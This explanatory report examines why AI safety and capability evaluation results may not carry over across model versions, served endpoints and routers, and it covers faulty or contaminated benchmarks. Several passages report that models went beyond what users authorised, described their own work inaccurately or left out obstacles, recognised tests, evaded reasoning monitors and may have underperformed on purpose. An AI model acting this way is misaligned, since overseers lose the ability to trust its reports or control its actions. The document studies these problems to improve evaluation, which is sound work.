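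Using the latest version is a sensible default because users can see what will change for them, but it causes problems when someone draws a trend from scores in successive cards. Suppose the o3 score in the GPT-5 card is 5 points higher than in the o3 card. OpenAI may have updated o3, the grader may have become more lenient, or the difference may be noise. A dated snapshot in each column heading would show whether o3 had changed, and rerunning the launch version on the new test would separate the effect of an update from grader changes and noise.

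### GPT-6 and the versions that followed

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of that generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes their training methods as similar to Astra's and presents the advances in alignment as carrying over to the smaller models. OpenAI added the two models to Astra's system card as an appendix and corrected the card that month. Similar training makes similar behaviour more likely, but the smaller models still needed separate tests.

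New versions arrived quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers disallowed content, users under 18, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads), health and factual errors. Unlike the August card for GPT-5.6, it also has a chapter on alignment, with tests of whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and mislead users about obstacles or a broken search tool. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists among its recent cards an addendum for a Luna update of 29 October. A result for "GPT-6 Luna" from September could therefore be two updates out of date by November.

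On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also relied on external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

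This is the clearest case here of a good result that would not have carried over to a later version. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world, and Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one of the company's tests. A version numbered only 0.1 higher fell short on the same kind of behaviour. Reports of the decision give no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. OpenAI found the decline only because it tested the new version rather than relying on the old results.

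GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test, but Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both tests concern whether a model stays within its permissions, so a developer that reran only one of them after an update could get a reassuring or a worrying result, depending on which it chose.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on 17 November with their own full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that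 GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor's test results from the summer would be a poor guide to how well it works on the November model.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well. In response, it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial fix. A model adjusted in this way needs retesting, because the results that revealed the weakness no longer describe it and its results on ordinary requests may also have changed.

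Comparisons of ability were less consistent. On OpenAI's tests for the "High" biology threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements in biology, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. In hacking, AISI placed the new model at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, knowingly or not. If so, a lower score after an update would be weak evidence of lower ability. But the results could also be mixed because the testers used different tasks, which often rank similar models differently.

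OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first such rating for a model it released to the public. In August it had skipped those tests for GPT-5.6 because the previous version was below the threshold. GPT-6.2 is a much later model, so its rating doesn't prove the August decision wrong, but OpenAI went from skipping the tests to releasing a model above the threshold within about three months.

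### What other developers publish

Anthropic's August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 resembles OpenAI's update cards. Anthropic judged the new model too similar to Opus 4 to require a full assessment under its policy, but it ran a smaller set of tests and kept the same level of protection.

Unlike OpenAI, Google gave a version of its model that uses extra computing its own model card. The card, published in August 2025, covers Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reported in it that Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google had also trained Deep Think to make better use of long reasoning, so parallel computing may not be the only cause. Still, anyone relying on the ordinary model's card would have missed this result.

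Meta's example concerns a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Meta advertised second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Meta noted in small print that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The weights people could download were different. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd, so the result did not carry over. Few claims that a result carries over between versions have been tested this directly.

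xAI's best-documented case is from July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change to the software that supplied Grok's instructions, which had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users, and said the change was independent of the underlying language model. An evaluation of the model alone would therefore not have detected it. xAI removed the faulty instructions, but its explanation didn't include results from any test of the change, before or after it was made.

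### How the carry-over claims have held up

OpenAI ran new tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2, so the table omits them. It also omits the GPT-4o update, where the problem was a missing test.

| Case | Claim | Stated ground | Has later evidence tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Dangerous-capability results from a near-final checkpoint apply to the release | Same base model, only incremental post-training | No; OpenAI published no scores for both checkpoints on the same tests |
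| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Implied: the advertised ranking reflects the model people can download | None; small print identified an experimental version | Yes, and it failed: 2nd became 32nd |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo's findings no longer describe the final model | Anthropic found and corrected a training fault | Partly; Anthropic's tests support it, but the card has no repeat by Apollo |
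| o3-pro, June 2025 | The o3 card covers it | Same underlying model | No published repeat of the dangerous-capability tests |
| GPT-5 thinking-pro, August 2025 | Safety results for gpt-5-thinking are strong proxies | Same model with more parallel computing | Only indirectly; GPT-5.5 and its Pro setting got similar results on two biology tests |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026: hacking | Results from near-final checkpoints apply to the release | No new training designed to improve hacking | No |
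| GPT-5.6, August 2026: self-improvement | Still below "High", as in July | Similar general abilities | No; the later "High" rating belongs to a different model |

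## Measuring changes in models served online

OpenAI's update cards cover changes that OpenAI chose to announce. Customers who use a model online can't inspect its weights, so they can judge only from its answers whether it is still the model that was tested. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. OpenAI offered all four versions as dated snapshots, so the study measures differences between known versions and isn't evidence of a secret change.

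### A lost habit or a lost ability

The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged about 4 characters, enough for only a yes or no. When the prompt asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the fall therefore came from the June version not following the instruction to reason. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly every composite right but only about 2% of the primes.

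The first version of the study used only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tested 500 composites and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". On a test made up of primes, that change in behaviour looks like a large loss of ability. They argue that a model acquires its abilities in its long and expensive original training, while cheap, regular fine-tuning changes how it behaves, and that nothing in the study showed a lost ability. They also criticised the study's coding test, which checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program. The June version added ordinary text around its code, so its replies failed even if the code was correct.

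Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84%, which it couldn't have done by always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes together and excluded any product with a factor below 30. The March version apparently recognised easy composites and guessed on hard ones. To score 84%, it must have got at least 68% of the easier composites right, even if it got every prime right. It therefore showed some ability that the June version didn't, but results from one fixed prompt aren't enough to tell whether the June version still had that ability.

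The distinction between losing an ability and changing behavior matters to testers of dangerous abilities, because a different prompt might restore the old score. It matters less to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can break a product, and that its users get little comfort from hearing that the ability remains. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

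### Comparing answers that vary anyway

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Turning it down to zero doesn't remove all the variation, since the chip a request runs on, and the other requests processed alongside it, can slightly alter the calculation. A tester therefore has to compare whole distributions of answers:

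1. Fix a set of prompts and settings.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt as a reference, from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date.
3. Send the same prompts to the service being checked.
4. Calculate one number for the distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. After perhaps 1,000 repeats, the tester knows how large the distance gets by chance.
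6. Report a difference if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An unchanged service will then set off a false alarm about 5% of the time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version of this for language models. Their distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which the two texts match:

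distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If paired answers match at 24% of positions within each set but at 18% between the sets, the distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. If the sets come from the same model, the expected distance is zero.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models, using 25 short Wikipedia passages as prompts to continue. With ten answers per prompt, the median power to detect quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) was 77.4%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The test was much weaker at detecting 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. This helps outsiders, who don't usually know what a provider has trained its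 model on.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints, each of them one of Meta's Llama models served by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. An endpoint counted as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights in at least half of ten repeats, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 11. Perplexity's copy of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

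A change in a model's output distribution doesn't necessarily mean it performs worse. In the team's coding test, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also questions the test's reliability. In its experiments, the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in the software that runs them. Both papers used answers of up to 50 tokens at the same temperature, so their results probably conflict because of differences in the models, the prompts or the number of samples.

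Testers who have a model's weights can also compare the service with a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Outsiders can't do this for closed frontier models because they don't have the weights.

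### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services report the highest few. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities reported for the first token of the reply. The test averages each token's log probability over repeated requests, compares the averages from two periods, and uses a permutation test to check whether the difference is more than chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The cheaper test was also more accurate on 290 deliberately altered copies of small open models, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.670. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA adapters were harder to detect because they change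 the weights much less.

The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. It flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one suspected change was probably cosmetic, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The team may have missed small changes, because it counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average.

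Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported token probabilities. A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, an unchanged model keeps producing both tokens, but even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one of them stop appearing. To find these prompts, the tester tries random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer, then samples them again later to check for changes. About three-quarters of the 131 endpoints in one search had at least one such prompt.

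Over 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and did not change back. One change matches an entry in Together AI's public log, which records that the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. Users could learn almost nothing about the new model from an evaluation of the old one. The team had chosen cheap endpoints, so 8 in 53 is a poor estimate of how often frontier developers' main services change.

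Neither method can distinguish a new model from new server software, or show whether a change matters. They are most useful as alarms that prompt a tester to repeat a proper evaluation. If a dated snapshot sets off no alarm for six months, that is fairly good evidence that its weights haven't changed, provided the company isn't recognising the test prompts and answering them with an old copy of the model.

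### How many prompts a small change requires

Detecting that a model has changed can take a few dozen tokens, but measuring a small rise in its failure rate takes far more. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts and an update raises this to 2%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. This gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. The tester would expect about 23 failures before the update and 46 after it. With 100 prompts, the expected numbers would be 1 and 2, which nobody could tell apart from luck.

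| Rise in failure rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | about 200 |
| 1% → 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The formula assumes independent prompts. Asking 23 prompts 100 times each would be a much weaker test, because failures tend to cluster on particular prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed if they fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the new version repeats every old failure and adds new ones, about 800 prompts would be enough. A daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes.

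### Counting the answers that change

An average score can hide changes that cancel out, as Reynolds pointed out. Chen and colleagues therefore also report "mismatch", the share of prompts on which two versions give different final answers. One of their tasks was to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy on this task rose by 17.6 points between March and June, but 77.2% of its answers changed.

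When a grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail, the equivalent is the share of prompts whose outcome changes:

share changed = (new failures + new passes) ÷ all prompts

If 40 of 1,000 prompts newly fail and 40 newly pass, the average score stays the same even though 8% of the results changed. It's better to publish the two counts separately, because someone who relies on the 40 prompts that now fail doesn't benefit from the 40 that now pass.

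The share of answers that changed also includes changes due to random sampling. If a model has probability p of passing a prompt, two runs of the same version will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a prompt it passes half the time and 18% for one it passes 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which reduces this randomness but doesn't eliminate it. A tester can measure what remains by running the old version twice and using the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline.

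The count treats all changes equally, whether a reply goes from a refusal to working instructions for a weapon or gets one digit of a sum wrong. It can also miss rare failures. If both versions pass all 300 prompts, the share changed is zero, but the new version could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%.

### Routing and fallback

These comparisons assume that one model answers every request, but many services have a router that sends easy questions to a smaller model. A service can also have a fallback, a second model that answers when the first is overloaded or blocked by a filter. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) call a router a safety policy as well as a way to save money, because it decides how much competence, evidence and human oversight each request receives. They add that a system close to its capacity might cut a conversation short or switch off a checking step.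 They propose a framework and don't measure how often this happens.

Suppose the large model fails on 1% of requests and the small one on 5%, and the router sends 20% of requests to the small one. The service's failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, nearly twice the rate found by testing only the large model. This average can also mislead, because routers don't choose at random. If every short medical question goes to the small model, people who ask them face a failure rate closer to 5%, and a tester who sends only difficult problems may never reach that model.

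Outsiders can sometimes estimate what share of requests a service sends to a model other than the one it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. The test asks for simple choices, such as a number or a colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. If the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of replies, the substitute in 20% and the relay in 50%, about a quarter of the requests went to the substitute.

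An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It reliably detected complete substitution among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The estimates of partial substitution come from simulations with stored answers. They assume that every request is equally likely to go to the substitute, which wouldn't be true of a router that sorts requests by difficulty. A relay can cause a false alarm by changing the system prompt while serving the right model. It can also evade detection by recognising the test questions and sending them to the genuine model.

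### Faults that Anthropic found in its own service

Companies can see their own routing and server records, so they can explain changes that outsiders can only detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that statement, but the account is unusually detailed.

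- Misrouting. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- Corrupted output. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Three models were affected, for between three days and just over a week.
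- A compiler fault. New code exposed an error in the software that translates programs for Google's chips, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

The misrouting affected some people far more than the averages suggest. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so later messages in the same conversation would probably go to the same wrong server.

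Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It had also relied too much on noisy tests, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a server processed together and whether debugging tools were running.

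The sample-size formula shows how hard the misrouting would have been to detect from average scores. Suppose Sonnet 4 failed 5% of tasks normally and 10% when requests were misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only to 5.04%, and detecting that increase would take about 4.7 million prompts per version. In the worst hour, the rate would have been 5.8%, and detecting that increase would still take about 12,500 prompts per version. Anthropic's remedies include using tests that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones and running quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. The second would be especially helpful here, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect misrouting.

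Another set of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different kind of cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and says the API, which developers' own programs use to reach the models, was unaffected. Willison (2026) quotes its description of one change. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug then repeated the clearing at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

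Neither hourly checks of the API nor a fresh evaluation through it would have detected the problem during those six weeks. To find it, a tester would have had to use Claude Code as customers do, including returning to a session after leaving it idle for an hour.

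## Audits of faulty and gamed evaluations

Sometimes the model and the service both work as intended and the fault lies in the test. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. On 11 May 2026 a notice on the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a human review, and on 12 June it released a corrected set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, perhaps because that figure includes errors that weren't fatal. A history of the test on systems-analysis.ru gives the details:

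| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Such errors lower the scores of stronger models more. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems rejected the right answer, a model that could solve every problem would have scored 62% on the original set, while one that could solve only 5% would have lost about 2 points. A test can therefore be accurate enough for one generation of models but badly misleading for the next. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a score that no honest run could have reached on the original set under the same assumption.

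Epoch reworded some problems and changed how it checks answers, so updating an old score requires running the model again on the reworded problems, not just regrading its stored answers.

### Working code that fails the test

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests check that the bug is fixed and nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

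OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was that the tests required details the task description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug in a maths function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

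The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Auditing only tasks chosen by failure also can't find tests so lenient that they pass code that doesn't work.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

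| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

In the Pro audit, engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents did so in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Nobody studied the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so both totals may be too low.

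The top score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but in the audit the agents judged only 531 tasks sound, and the engineers only 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 faulty tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and about 69 by the engineers'. On the other faulty tasks it passed, the model presumably guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix or found it somewhere.

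### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Few organisations can afford to have six engineers read every question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistics to decide which questions people should read first. They collect the right and wrong answers of many models and assume, as most people who publish an average score do, that the average captures a model's ability. It follows mathematically that every question fits the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

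chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If a more able model has a better chance of answering every question correctly, scores on any two questions should be positively correlated across models, or at worst uncorrelated, and scores on each question should be positively correlated with the total score. A question that correlates negatively with other questions or with the total score is worth checking.

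Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 overall. The best three answer a sound but hard question correctly and the other two get it wrong, so the correlation between results on that question and total scores is 0.87. The answer key for a second question contains a common mistake that only the two weakest models make, so only they are marked correct. The correlation is then −0.87, and the question goes to the top of the reviewers' list.

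Experts read the 50 questions that a method had ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. Many were trivial mistakes in grading, such as accepting "$7" but not "$7.00". In a Thai exam, software that converted scanned pages into text had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the right answer from the options.

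One faulty question in AIR-Bench, a safety test, was a slang request for a story about a scheming South Asian businesswoman, whom it called a "bird". Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird got better safety scores, so a later model that understood slang better would have seemed less safe.

Corrections like these can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second from top afterwards, although the model itself had not changed. A buyer who had rejected it because of the first ranking would have relied on a result that was wrong from the start.

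How common faults are depends on what counts as a fault. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid. In the paper, however, the 5% refers to questions in GSM8K, and the labels the team used mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or nearly 9%. When the team also counted grading faults, about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, almost all because of grading faults. OpenAI's o1 model, used as a first reviewer on those 100, was correct on 98% of the questions it called invalid.

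An 84% success rate among flagged questions does not measure how many faulty questions remain. If every model fails a question because the answer key is wrong, there is no variation to correlate, so the statistics can't flag it. Models with similar training data may also share the same mistakes. A good question can be wrongly flagged if it tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. That is feasible for a public benchmark, but a private test of dangerous abilities may have been run on only a handful of models.

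### When the runs are right and the analysis is wrong

METR's time horizons depend on a statistical model as well as on tasks. METR (2026) explains the calculation, which fits a curve to each AI model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised high values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

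Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks. If the curve's slope, β, is 1.2, the predicted success rate falls to 50% at 12.7 hours, but if β is 1, it falls to 50% at 16 hours. For strong models, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, so a flatter curve lengthens the horizon. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR had kept the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate the horizons without rerunning the tasks.

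After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices matter. In one trial, it replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better scores, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) notes in the release of its current task suite that only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, while the other 26 have estimates. Correcting for that uncertainty might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

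These alternatives mostly fall within METR's previously published confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. The March correction therefore mainly affected people who had used the point estimates without the intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from the old and new task suites separately and links to the code and raw data, so outsiders can check the analysis for mistakes of this kind, but they can't check the private tasks.

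### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, on 3 September and replaced them on 22 September. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the replacement to a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. The entry doesn't include the old scores or describe what was misconfigured, so readers can't tell from the card how large the error was or whether it raised or lowered the scores.

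Rerunning an older model under the new model's settings might have exposed the mistake, because the older model's score would have changed for no apparent reason. For HealthBench, OpenAI probably reused stored results instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and average answer lengths in Astra's card are identical to those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) from June, with the lengths matching to the character, and a fresh run would almost certainly have differed slightly. Rerunning Sol wouldn't have helped, though, if the mistake affected only Astra, for example because somebody had loaded the wrong checkpoint.

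OpenAI used GPT-5.5 as a reference model to check its method for predicting how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content. The method had Sol write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI ran the same procedure on GPT-5.5 and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content. OpenAI couldn't check the predictions it had made before GPT-5.5's release because the procedure had changed too much since then.

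The scoring rule can change the ranking even when every run is sound. HealthBench's grader tends to reward longer answers, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment (64.2 to 63.1) but lower after it (50.9 to 57.7), because its answers were about 45% longer. A trend line that mixed old unadjusted scores with new adjusted ones would show a false decline.

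Some figures in Astra's launch announcement were changed or removed within a day. Forlini compared copies of the page that an internet archive had saved on 3 September with the live page the next day, when she wrote her article.

| Measure | First version | Later on 3 September | When Forlini wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
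| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that OpenAI had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models. That plausibly explains the smallest change, a rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it is a poor explanation for a hallucination rate that halves and then returns to exactly its first value, which looks more like two different measurements. OpenAI said the 11.5% hacking score came from a reasoning level that customers can't use, and that it was considering going back to 5.5%.

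Not all of the changes favored Astra, although Forlini's headline says OpenAI boosted Astra's figures. Raising Sol's hacking score made Astra's lead look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained between 1 and 2 points on the professional version of HealthBench.

The announcement also stated that each score was the highest from any effort setting. This may explain why journalists saw 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a draft and 99.99% in the live version, since ARC Prize got almost the same two scores at the "max" and "high" settings. Picking the best of several settings also inflates scores through random error. If six settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

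The system card has a dated log, with six entries for September alone, though even a complete log can record only the mistakes someone has noticed. The changes to the announcement are known because an archive happened to save copies at the right times. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wasn't surprised by late changes but would like companies to report what had changed in the assessment.

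### Answers that a model remembers or looks up

While auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning cited the software release that introduced the parameter, information that could only have come from training. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the full set. Contamination was therefore raising the score while bad tests were lowering it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

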